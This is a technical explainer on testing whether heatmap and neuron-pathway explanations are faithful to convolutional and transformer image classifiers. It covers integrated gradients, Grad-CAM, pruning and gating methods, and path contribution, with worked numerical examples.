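# Testing whether heatmap and pathway explanations are faithful to an image classifier

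## Heatmaps, pathways and what faithfulness means

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "horse" or "car". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which learn millions of internal numbers, called weights, from labelled pictures. Nobody writes down the rules these networks follow, so researchers have built tools that try to explain their predictions after training. A heatmap, or saliency map, gives each pixel a score for its importance to one prediction. A pathway is a set of connected neurons or channels inside the network that supposedly carries the prediction from input to output. Either explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network uses to make its prediction, and either can look reasonable without being faithful.

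### From pixels to probabilities

A colour picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The first convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of weights that covers, say, 3 by 3 pixels. The network slides each filter across the picture. At every position it multiplies the pixel values by the filter's weights, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. Each filter's outputs form a new grid, called a channel or feature map, and each value in the grid is the activation of one neuron. The next layer's filters work on all the previous layer's channels, so neurons deeper in the network respond to larger patches of the picture. Many networks also shrink the grids, for instance by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

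Between layers the network applies an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron with zero activation on the unaltered input, the clean image, is a silent neuron (some papers call it dead). Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole network as one nested formula,

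$$f(x) = W^m\phi(W^{m-1}\phi(\dots\phi(W^1x + b^1)\dots) + b^{m-1}) + b^m,$$

where x is the picture, each W holds the weights of a layer, each b its biases, and φ is the activation function. Without φ the formula would collapse into a single weighted sum of the pixels, and anyone could read a pixel's influence straight from its weight. With ReLU in place, a pixel's influence depends on which neurons are active, and that changes from picture to picture.

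The last layer produces one number per class, called the logit or class score. A function called softmax then converts the logits S into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of class c is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S) over all classes. If the logits for dog, cat and car are 2, 1 and 0, the dog probability is about 0.67. If a change to the picture lowers the cat logit to −1 and leaves the other two the same, the dog probability rises to about 0.84, although the evidence for a dog has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits for this reason when they generated pictures typical of a class.

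### Five ways to make a heatmap

The simplest heatmap is the input gradient. Simonyan and colleagues took the derivative of the class logit with respect to every pixel, which measures how fast the logit would change if that pixel changed slightly. Their map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel, or the largest absolute value across the three colour channels if the image is in colour. One backward pass from the logit through the layers to the pixels computes all the derivatives.

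The effect of a tiny change in an input can be a misleading measure of that input's importance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output goes from 0 to 1, so x is responsible for the whole change. But the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the input gradient at x = 2 is zero and would mark the only input as irrelevant.

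Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). Ordinary backpropagation stops the backward signal at every ReLU whose neuron is inactive, and the guided version also stops the signal wherever it is negative. A pixel can therefore stand out only if some path connects it to the output along which every hidden neuron is active and every derivative is positive, as *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains. The resulting pictures are sparse and crisp, but Wang and colleagues point out that they cannot show evidence against a class.

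Integrated gradients deals with the flat-function problem by looking at more than one point. The user chooses a reference image x′, often all black (many papers call it the baseline), and fades from it to the real picture x in a straight line. The method averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance that each pixel has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 G_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha, \qquad G_i(\alpha) = \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right|_{(1-\alpha)x' + \alpha x}$$

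Here F is the network's output for the class, i is the pixel, and G_i(α) is the gradient for that pixel at the blended picture (1 − α)x′ + αx. The value of α runs from 0 at the reference image x′ to 1 at the real picture x. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of this range and 0 for the second, so its average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

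The scores depend on the reference image, sometimes heavily. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of the function f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), each input gets a score of ½. With the reference (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. Each pair of scores is correct for its own reference. In a photograph compared with a black reference image, the factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero at every black pixel, so a black pixel scores zero even if the network depends on it.

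Grad-CAM starts from the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It averages the gradient of the class logit over all positions in each channel to get a single weight for that channel. It then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds up the results, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the map to the size of the image. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) lists 512 channels at this depth in VGG16 and 2,048 in ResNet50, two networks that appear in many of these studies. The grids at this layer are coarse, so a Grad-CAM map is a smooth patch of colour and cannot pick out single pixels.

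An optimised mask gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with the reference image. A program searches for the mask by adjusting it step by step towards a goal, such as keeping the class logit high with only a tenth of the picture, or lowering it as far as possible by hiding a small area. Fong and Vedaldi's original version, as Sarpong and Commey describe it, penalises large and ragged masks; a later one, Extremal Perturbations, fixes the area in advance. The search is slow, and Zhang and McMillan needed 33.5 seconds per map for Extremal Perturbations on one graphics card. An optimised mask also differs in kind from a gradient at the clean image, because its scores reflect how the network behaves on hundreds of partly hidden pictures that it would never otherwise be given.

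### What a pathway adds

A heatmap is a claim about where in the image the evidence for a prediction lies, while a pathway is a claim about which channels in which layers carried that prediction. The same heatmap can be correct for two networks with different pathways, since they may use the same pixels but process them differently.

Integrated gradients gives identical attributions to any two networks that produce identical outputs for every possible input, however they are built. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it a defect when an attribution method does not do this. The requirement is sensible for a heatmap, but it means that an integrated-gradients map cannot show which of two such networks produced it. A pathway, by contrast, has to differ wherever the internal computation differs.

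There are also far more candidate pathways. The network of Simonyan and colleagues, small by later standards, has one convolutional layer of 64 filters and four of 256. Choosing one channel per layer already gives about 275 billion routes, before counting sets of routes. No tester can try them all, so every pathway method uses a shortcut to find candidates, and the shortcut may pick the wrong ones.

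### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished plausibility from faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about language software. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They thought it dangerous to confuse the two, and suggested that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of heatmaps for breast X-rays, more plainly describes a faithful map as one that marks the pixels the classifier uses.

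*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a classifier that relied on a watermark. The paper compares a deep neural network with a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older technique without convolutional layers. Both were accurate on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a small, previously unnoticed source tag in a corner. Heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but the corner with the tag for the Fisher-vector classifier. The researchers then checked this by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures considerably weakened the Fisher-vector classifier's decision and left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's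 prediction from "car" to "horse".

A heatmap that outlines the horse would be roughly faithful to the deep network but, over the same photograph, unfaithful to the Fisher-vector classifier, and nobody could tell this by looking at the map. Convolutional networks can also rely on something other than the object. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that a pretrained VGG16 uses watermarks of Chinese characters to predict the class "carton". *Mark My Words* (2023) tested 20 networks trained on the photograph collection ImageNet and found that up to 285 of GoogLeNet's 1,000 output classes were susceptible to Chinese watermarks.

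This is why overlap with a hand-drawn box around the object is poor evidence of faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey note that a map can match the box perfectly while the model relies on something outside it. Sharpness is also poor evidence. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with its variant Grad-CAM++ on 200 test images. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond. When the researchers showed the network only the region that Grad-CAM++ marked, its confidence dropped by 97.4% on average, and they judged the sharper maps less faithful. Part of that drop may have occurred simply because a tighter map leaves less of the picture visible. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the network needed only the fingers.

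A map can also make the opposite mistake and mark a watermark that the network has not learned to rely on. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs. They trained some networks with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, some with it on half of each, and some without any. The first group learned the shortcut, and their AUROC (the chance that a model ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with the class. But five attribution methods marked the watermark strongly in all three groups. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance of that area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output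 of a plain edge-detection filter.

These figures do not show whether the maps were unfaithful. The networks that had never seen a watermark scored 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.85 when most dogs and few cats had one, so the watermark evidently affected their output, and a map that highlights it could be faithful. The experiment shows that a map highlighting a watermark is weak evidence that the network learned a shortcut. Cutting and pasting the tag, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, gives stronger evidence.

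### Agreement and validity

The definition "reflects what the network uses" is too loose to test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter one, written for language models, though nothing in it depends on text. Under it, an attribution is faithful only relative to a family of interventions (a specified set of changes to the input or to the inside of the model) and a tolerance ξ. The attribution must satisfy two conditions.

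- Agreement: the scores predict what each intervention does to the output. If Δ is the change in logit that the tester observes and Δ̂ the change that the scores imply, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ.
- Validity: the interventions belong to a family that training has prepared the model for.

Suppose the integrated-gradients scores in one patch of a picture add up to 3, and blackening the patch lowers the logit by 4. The error is 1, so for this intervention the map agrees with the network at a tolerance of 1 but not at 0.5. Grad-CAM values are not in units of the logit, so they imply no particular Δ̂. With such maps, a tester can only check for a weaker form of agreement, for example that hiding high-ranked pixels lowers the logit more than hiding low-ranked ones.

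Validity is the harder condition to meet for image classifiers. Most were not trained on photographs with blacked-out regions, so blacking out a region can lower the logit both by removing evidence and by making the picture unfamiliar. There are exceptions. Simonyan and colleagues happened to train their network on pictures with random parts set to zero, so zeroing parts of a picture is a fairer intervention there. For changes inside a model, Madsen and colleagues ask that edited values stay within the range that occurs in practice. Setting one ReLU channel to zero usually meets this condition because such channels are often near zero anyway, but setting two hundred to zero at once may produce a state that no picture could cause.

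Applied strictly, the validity condition would disqualify most published pixel tests, but it is more useful as a warning about how to interpret them. Under the definition, a claim that a map is faithful must also specify the size of the patches and how they are filled, because the same map can pass with small blurred patches and fail with large black ones. The definition is one of several formal criteria, and no attribution method can meet all the reasonable ones at once.

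### Output faithfulness and internal faithfulness

Agreement, as defined above, concerns the output. Zhang and McMillan distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Output faithfulness is how much the marked features control the model's output when someone changes them. Internal faithfulness is how far that control runs through the same internal computation that produced the clean prediction, meaning the prediction on the unaltered picture.

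A network with two channels shows the difference. In this example, the dog logit is the sum of channels A and B. On the clean image, A is 5 and B is 0, so the logit is 5 and comes entirely from A. A tester then hides every pixel except those that a heatmap marks. On this altered image, A is 0 and B is 5. The logit is still 5, so a test that measures only the output gives the heatmap a perfect score. Setting A to zero reveals the problem, because the logit falls to 0 on the clean image but stays at 5 on the altered one. In this failure, known as rerouting, the marked pixels do control the output, but through a channel that contributed nothing to the original prediction.

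Output faithfulness is enough for someone who wants to know which parts of a picture suffice to trigger the label "dog", but someone who wants to know why the network said "dog" for this particular picture also needs internal faithfulness. A pathway is a claim about what happens inside the network, so a test that only checks whether the output is preserved leaves its main claim untested. Internal faithfulness has no natural pass mark, because hiding any part of a picture changes the hidden activity to some extent. Zhang and McMillan say that their measures rank methods against each other and do not certify any of them.

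### What a tester decides first

Before running a test, the tester has to decide which prediction to explain. This is usually the class with the highest score on the clean image, whether or not that class is correct. If the image is misclassified, a map for the true label explains a class the network did not predict. The tester also has to choose between the logit and the probability, which can change differently, as in the dog and cat example above.

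A faithfulness test has to target what the explanation describes. Blackening pixels can provide evidence for or against a heatmap, but reveals little about which channels the classifier relied on. Zeroing channels can help test a pathway, but even if it shows that forty channels matter, the paths themselves must be tested to show how the connections between those channels contribute to the prediction.

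Testers need to choose the intervention with the same care. They can replace pixels with black, a blurred copy or values interpolated from neighbouring pixels, and can replace channel activations with zero or an average. The amount they replace also matters. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* replaced between 1% and 20% of the breast pixels, on images where the median lesion covers 1.3% of the breast.

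Finally, a drop in the score means little without a comparison. The mammography audit offers two good ones. To test whether a classifier relies on a lesion, the researchers filled it in from the surrounding tissue, measured the fall in the classifier's score, and subtracted the average fall for up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. They also ran their analysis on a map that marks small bright spots without using a classifier, to tell how much of a result came from the image alone. For channels, the equivalent is a size-matched random control, in which the tester removes the same number of randomly chosen channels to check whether losing any forty would have made the network fail.

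## Finding the neurons that make up a pathway

Most pathway methods produce a mask, a list with a 1 for every unit that belongs to the pathway and a 0 for every other unit. The units can be channels or single neurons. VGG16 has 4,224 channels and about 13 million neurons in its convolutional layers, so no program can try every mask. Each method instead selects units with its own rule, which is based on an assumption about what makes a neuron part of a prediction.

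### The pruning objective

Engineers prune a network by deleting parts that it can do without, usually to make it smaller or faster. The same idea can be applied to one image at a time. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, write the goal as

$$\min_m\ \mathcal{L}\big(\Phi(x),\ \Phi(x;\, m \odot a)\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|m\|_0 \le \kappa$$

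Here Φ(x) is the network's output on the clean image and a is the list of all activations. Multiplying a by the mask m, entry by entry, sets the unselected neurons to zero. The loss 𝓛 measures how much this changes the output, ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask, and κ is the largest number of neurons allowed. Lowering κ until the output starts to change gives the smallest mask that leaves the output unchanged.

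The assumption is that neurons which can reproduce the output are the neurons that produced it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example that shows why this is doubtful. (Like many recent papers, theirs calls a pathway a circuit.) A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six nodes:

- node 1 copies x₂
- nodes 2 and 3 copy x₁
- nodes 4 and 5 are 1 when the inputs differ
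- node 6 is always 0

The output is 1 if an odd number of nodes are 1, and it always equals x₂. Node 1 alone is enough to reproduce it. Nodes 2 and 4 together are also enough, and neither can be dropped. The two masks share no nodes and both match the full network on every input, so comparing outputs cannot show which is the real pathway.

The smallest mask is also easy to miss. A greedy search, which removes one node at a time as long as the output stays the same, can remove node 6 but then stops at five nodes, because removing any one of them changes the output.

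A mask that works on the tested images may fail on images very close to them. Hadad and colleagues searched for sets of filters in small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. A greedy search that checked the output only on sample images took a fraction of a second and kept 16.5 filters on average. Only 46.5% of these sets kept the error within the permitted limit for every slight alteration of the images. A second version removed a filter only after proving that the error would stay within this limit for all such alterations. It kept 19.2 filters on average and took about 50 minutes.

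### Distillation guided routing

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, made the search manageable by replacing the zeros and ones with adjustable numbers called gates. Their method, distillation guided routing, multiplies each channel by its own gate λ. A gate of 0 removes the channel, a gate of 1 leaves it alone, and a gate of 1.2 amplifies it by a fifth. The network's weights stay fixed. For each image, a program looks for non-negative gates that minimise

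$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i \;+\; \gamma \sum_k |\lambda_k|$$

where p_i is the original network's probability for class i and q_i is the gated network's. The first term, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. It comes from distillation, a technique for training a small network to copy the outputs of a large one. The second term is an L1 penalty, which charges for the total size of the gates.

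The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the clean image through the network and record the probabilities and the top class.
2. Set every gate to 1.
3. Adjust the gates in 30 gradient steps with γ = 0.05, keeping each gate between 0 and 10.
4. Among the steps that left the top class unchanged, keep the gates with the lowest loss. If there are none, return the whole network as the pathway.

The true label plays no role, so the method can also be applied to a wrong prediction.

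An L1 penalty pushes large and small gates down equally hard, so a gate falls to zero unless the cross-entropy term counteracts it. With the paper's learning rate (0.1) and momentum (0.9), the penalty alone would take 29 of the 30 steps to close a gate that starts at 1, and 13 steps to close one that starts at 0.3. The starting values therefore influence which channels survive, and Khakzar and colleagues found that random starting values led to quite different pathways.

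The method kept an average of 13.51% of VGG16's channels across ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Wang, Su and colleagues call this share the "sparsity", so lower is better in their paper. Khakzar and colleagues use "sparsity" for the share removed and report the same result as about 87%. The supplementary material gives 22.43% of channels kept for AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and 12.02% for ResNet50.

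Two simpler methods kept far more of VGG16, 89.23% and 88.77%. They repeatedly deleted the 2% of weights or channels with the smallest values and stopped once the top class changed. The comparison is not entirely even, because gates can amplify the surviving channels to make up for the missing ones and the simpler methods could not. Amplification can also produce activations in the gated network that the clean image never produced.

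The gated network had the same top-1 accuracy as the full network, 70.79%. This is not evidence for the pathways, because step 4 rejects any gates that change the top class. Top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the five highest-scoring classes, is more informative. It fell slightly, from 89.99% to 88.54%.

### Scoring neurons by their contribution

Removing some neurons can activate others. For example, a neuron that receives +3 from one channel and −5 from another is inactive on the clean image. If pruning removes the second channel, the neuron's activation becomes 3 and the pruned network can use it. Khakzar and colleagues found originally inactive neurons in the pathways of every pruning method they tried. They proposed selecting neurons by their contribution to the original prediction instead.

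A neuron's marginal contribution is the change in the output when that neuron alone goes to zero. Measuring it directly would take one run of the network per neuron, so they estimate it from the gradient:

$$c = |\Phi(x) - \Phi(x;\, a \leftarrow 0)| \approx \left| a\, \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial a} \right|$$

One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all neurons. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly as the activation a falls to zero, but it can be far off if other neurons switch on or off during that change.

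The second version applies integrated gradients to neurons instead of pixels, fading a layer's activations in from zero to their clean values in 50 steps:

$$c = a \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \Phi(\alpha a;\, x)}{\partial a}\, d\alpha$$

Zero is easier to defend as a reference value for neurons than black is for pixels, because an output of zero from a ReLU neuron usually means the feature it detects is absent. Both formulas give an inactive neuron a score of zero, so neither selects it when the cut-off is above zero.

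Khakzar and colleagues turn scores into a pathway by ranking the neurons of all layers by score in one list and keeping those at or above a cut-off. The tester sets the cut-off by choosing what share of neurons to keep. In most of their experiments, Khakzar and colleagues kept 10% of the neurons in VGG16 and 30% in ResNet50, but the method doesn't determine the right share.

They justify using a single list for all layers by completeness, which means that with integrated gradients, the scores in each layer add up to the change in output when that whole layer is set to zero. But the list still tends to favor layers with fewer neurons. VGG16's first convolutional layer has 3.2 million neurons and its last has about 100,000. If both layers' scores have the same total, the average score is 32 times lower in the first layer, so a common cut-off will tend to select a smaller share of its neurons.

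### Four neurons scored by hand

In a small example, an image has two pixels, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and the network has four hidden ReLU neurons. The class logit is the sum of the four activations, each multiplied by its output weight.

| Neuron | Input to the ReLU | Activation | Output weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ + x₂ | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2x₂ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 2x₁ + x₂ | 5 | −1 | −5 |
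| D | x₁ − x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The logit is 6 + 4 − 5 + 1 = 6. It is linear in the activations, so the gradient estimate is exact, and integrated gradients gives the same numbers with their signs.

With a budget of two neurons, the marginal-contribution score selects A and C, because it ignores signs and scores the four neurons 6, 4, 5 and 1. The integrated-gradients score keeps the signs, so it ranks C last and selects A and B. With the same budget, the pruning objective can select A alone, because A already gives a logit of 6 and the other three contributions cancel out.

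The first two answers differ in whether evidence against a class belongs in its pathway. Neuron C lowered the logit by 5, so it influenced the prediction without supporting it. The example also shows that neurons with high contributions are not necessarily sufficient on their own. With all other neurons set to zero, A and C give a logit of 1, while A and B give 10.

Layer-wise relevance paths use a different cut-off. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) starts with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the logit backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons of each layer. In every layer, the method then selects the neurons with the largest positive relevance until their total exceeds a share α of the logit. In the example, the relevance scores equal the contributions. With α = 0.8 the total must exceed 4.8, so A is enough, while with α = 1 it must exceed 6, so the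 path also needs B. The cut-off applies to each layer separately, so no layer is left empty, but the width of the path can vary a lot. At α = 0.8, the method selected on average 13.3% of the neurons per layer in a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, and 51.9% in one trained on ten ImageNet classes.

### From a pathway to a heatmap

A selected pathway can also produce a heatmap, which Khakzar and colleagues call the pathway gradient. They freeze every neuron outside the pathway at its value on the clean image, rather than setting it to zero. This leaves the output and the selected activations unchanged, but the frozen neurons no longer respond to the pixels and pass no gradient back. The heatmap is the gradient of this frozen network's output with respect to the pixels.

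Their argument for using the gradient rests on local linearity. A ReLU network behaves as a plain weighted sum of the pixels as long as no neuron switches on or off. If z is a neuron's value before the ReLU, the distance from the image to the point where that neuron switches is

$$\frac{|z|}{\|\nabla_x z\|}$$

where ∇ₓz is the gradient of z with respect to the pixels. The nearest switching point limits the region in which the network is linear. Freezing a neuron removes its switching point, so only the selected neurons matter. Each of these has a non-zero score, therefore a positive activation, therefore a positive z, and so it lies some distance from switching. Around the clean image there must then be a region in which the frozen network is exactly linear and its gradient is constant. The proof does not work for a pathway that contains silent neurons.

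In the four-neuron example, the switching distances for A, B, C and D are 2.12, 1, 2.24 and 0.71. The full network is therefore linear within 0.71 of the picture. If the pathway is A and C, freezing B at 2 and D at 1 extends that distance to 2.12. The frozen logit is 2(x₁ + x₂) − (2x₁ + x₂) + 5 = x₂ + 5. It still equals 6 on the clean picture, and its gradient is 0 for the first pixel and 1 for the second. If the pathway is A and B, the gradient is 2 and 6, while the full network's input gradient is 1 and 4. The heatmap therefore depends on the selection rule, and it is zero at the first pixel if the rule selects A and C.

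The guarantee is only that a linear region exists, with no minimum size. The unfrozen network also has such a region unless some neuron is exactly at its switching point. Freezing often enlarges the region, but not always, because in deeper layers it also changes the gradients of the selected neurons.

Khakzar and colleagues tested the heatmaps by randomising weights and removing pixels and took the good results as confirmation that they had selected the right neurons. Those tests support the heatmaps more directly than the pathway.

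### A second network that predicts the pathway

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways*, trained a separate network, GEN-CNP, to produce the mask. GEN-CNP takes as input the classifier's activations after every ReLU layer. It extracts patterns from each layer, shrinks them to a common size, and scores the patterns of all layers together. It then enlarges the scores to the size of each original layer and rounds them to 0 or 1, giving a mask over single neurons.

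No one knows the correct pathways for real classifiers, so the generator cannot learn from examples of them. It learns by minimising

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(H(X;\, P \otimes A),\ H(X)\big) + \beta\, \|P\|_2^2$$

where H is the classifier, X the image, A the activations and P the mask. The first part is a distillation loss, the cross-entropy between the masked and the original prediction. The second penalises large masks. For a mask of zeros and ones, the squared L2 norm is simply the number of neurons kept, so this is the pruning objective again with a price per neuron in place of a fixed budget. The weights α and β set that price (α was 1 and β between 0.0005 and 0.05).

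Because the generator is penalized for keeping neurons rather than held to a fixed number, it can keep more for one image than for another. Lin and colleagues present this as an advance on earlier methods, which they say use one sparsity for all images. That is true of methods that apply a fixed cut-off to contribution scores, but the gates in distillation guided routing already kept a share that varied between images, with a reported spread of 4.19 percentage points around the average on VGG16.

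The bigger change is that GEN-CNP learns from a whole dataset. Deep layers usually separate the classes better than early ones, and because the second stage scores all layers together, class information from the deep layers can affect which early neurons it selects. Lin and colleagues wanted this because it makes the pathways for two pictures of dogs more alike, and in their tests, pathways within a class overlapped more than they did with other methods. But they write that perfectly class-relevant pathways in all layers would be less faithful to the classifier, so they aimed for a balance.

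A low distillation loss is only limited evidence that a mask explains a particular prediction. A mask that fits dogs in general may preserve the prediction "dog" for a photograph even if the classifier relied on something unusual in it, such as a watermark. Anyone explaining that prediction needs to check that the mask changes when the evidence in the picture changes.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

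Several recent methods extend these ideas to vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and use attention to exchange information between them. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) select one neuron per layer. Starting from the first layer, they try each neuron together with those already chosen, gradually scale the whole group's activations up from zero, and keep the neuron that gives the highest joint score. In ViT-B-16, a transformer with 12 layers, setting the 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced accuracy by 2.40%. Removing the most active neuron in each layer instead made almost no difference.

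However, the joint score does not measure the change in the output, because it multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradients of all the chosen neurons instead of just its own. For one model the average score was 1.0086, although the output is a probability and cannot change by more than 1. The removal experiment is better evidence than the score.

In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) train a pixel mask that preserves both the prediction and the hidden activations, then keep the channels in each layer with the largest activations on the masked image. They score each connection by multiplying the size of its weights by the activation of the source channel. However, size is a poor substitute for contribution. In the four-neuron example, ranking by size would put C first, even though it is the only neuron that counts against the class.

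Other work divides an image's pathway into parts. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) follows links between neurons to build several circuits per image, each for one visual concept. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) starts a separate path from each important neuron in a high layer, such as one that responds to a fox's eye. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) scores each path from input to output.

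Learned gates are still used, but now often for a whole class instead of one image. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) learns channel gates on a frozen network from up to 1,024 images per class. It then tests whether the selected channels are sufficient, by keeping only those channels, and necessary, by removing them.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), which also learns class circuits, adds two useful controls. It compares the sizes of circuits only when they reproduce their models' decisions about equally well, because tolerating more mistakes always allows a smaller circuit. It also compares the learned circuits with random circuits of the same size. The learned circuits agreed with their models on about 90% of test images, and the random ones agreed on at most 67.9%.

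All the masks described so far select units, not the connections between them. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) select connections in vision transformers. They pair each photograph with a copy in which a program has replaced the object with plausible background. For each connection, they replace the signal from the original photograph with the signal from the copy, and drop the connection if the target logit barely changes. The replacement values come from a realistic picture, so they are less likely than zeros to put the network in a state it has never encountered. However, the resulting circuits describe a class, and the network may use only some of their connections for a single photograph.

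The table lists what each main method optimises or ranks, and what still needs a separate test.

| Method | What it optimises or ranks | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning objective | Match with the clean output, within a budget of neurons | Whether the kept neurons supported the prediction on the clean image |
| Distillation guided routing | Match with the clean class probabilities, plus small gates | Whether the amplified channels play their original role, and whether other starting values give the same pathway |
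| Activation × gradient | Estimated output change from zeroing one neuron | The effect of removing many neurons at once, and whether the selected ones are sufficient |
| Integrated gradients on neurons | Each neuron's share of the output as its layer fades in from zero | Whether the selected neurons are sufficient, and whether another reference value gives the same ranking |
| Pathway gradient | No search of its own; takes the gradient of the frozen network | Influence of the pixels through the frozen neurons |
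| GEN-CNP | Match with the clean prediction, plus few neurons, over a whole dataset | Whether the mask reflects this image or only its class |
| NPC decision path | Largest positive relevance in each layer, up to a share of the logit | Whether relevance predicts the effect of removing a neuron |
| Neuron path in transformers | Joint score of one neuron per layer | Neurons in the attention parts, and combinations that the greedy search misses |
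| Connection circuits in transformers | Few connections that preserve the target logit | Whether one image uses all the connections of its class circuit |

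## Measuring how much each single path contributes

A contribution score measures a neuron's net effect, so it can miss large effects that cancel out. Suppose an active neuron raises the class logit by 5 through one later neuron and lowers it by 5 through another. Its contribution is zero, so a method that ranks neurons by contribution leaves it out of the pathway, even though blocking either route would change the logit by 5.

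Features in an image can suppress a network's units as well as activate them. In the ImageNet classifier InceptionV1, for example, windows above wheels activate a unit that detects cars, while wheels above windows suppress it. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Shenghua Liu and colleagues, November 2026) gives this example. Its method, Complete Path Contribution, scores single paths, each of which starts at one pixel, passes through one neuron in each layer and ends at the output.

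### From pixel scores to path scores

Integrated gradients fades the picture in from a reference image and divides the change in output among the pixels. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) divides the same change among the neurons of a hidden layer. By the chain rule, the output's gradient at a pixel is a sum over the layer's neurons, where each term is the effect of the pixel on the neuron times the effect of the neuron on the output. A neuron's conductance is its share of the change, added up over all pixels and the whole fade.

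Khakzar and colleagues scale a layer's activations up from zero directly, whereas conductance scales the image, which changes the activations in turn. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) proves that conductance is the same as integrating gradients along the route the hidden activations take as the image is scaled.

Dhamdhere and colleagues checked their conductance scores by removing filters one at a time from an ImageNet network, on 100 images. The fall in the logit had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and only 0.07 with activation. Gradient times activation had a higher correlation, 0.92, but they point out that this test favours it because removing a single filter is nearly the same calculation.

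Path contribution applies the chain rule at every layer instead of just one. The score of the path through neurons i₀, i₁, …, i_L is

$$C_{i_0,\dots,i_L} = (x_{i_0}-x'_{i_0})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial A^L_{i_L}}{\partial A^{L-1}_{i_{L-1}}}\cdots\frac{\partial A^1_{i_1}}{\partial A^0_{i_0}}\,d\alpha$$

where A is an activation, layer 0 is the picture, layer L is the output, and α runs from the reference image to the real picture. The products for all the paths that leave a pixel add up to that pixel's gradient. The sum of their scores is therefore the pixel's integrated-gradients score, and the sum over all pixels is the full change in output, F(x) − F(x′). Adding up only the paths through one neuron gives its conductance. Liu and colleagues call this property hierarchical completeness.

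In a plain ReLU network, each derivative equals the connection's weight while the receiving neuron is active, and zero otherwise. A path's score is therefore the change in its pixel, times the product of its weights, times the fraction of the fade during which all its neurons are active.

The network with four hidden neurons from the previous section shows how the sums work. Its pixels are x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the reference is black, and all four neurons are active throughout the fade.

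| | Through A | Through B | Through C | Through D | Pixel score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From x₁ | 4 | 0 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| From x₂ | 2 | 4 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
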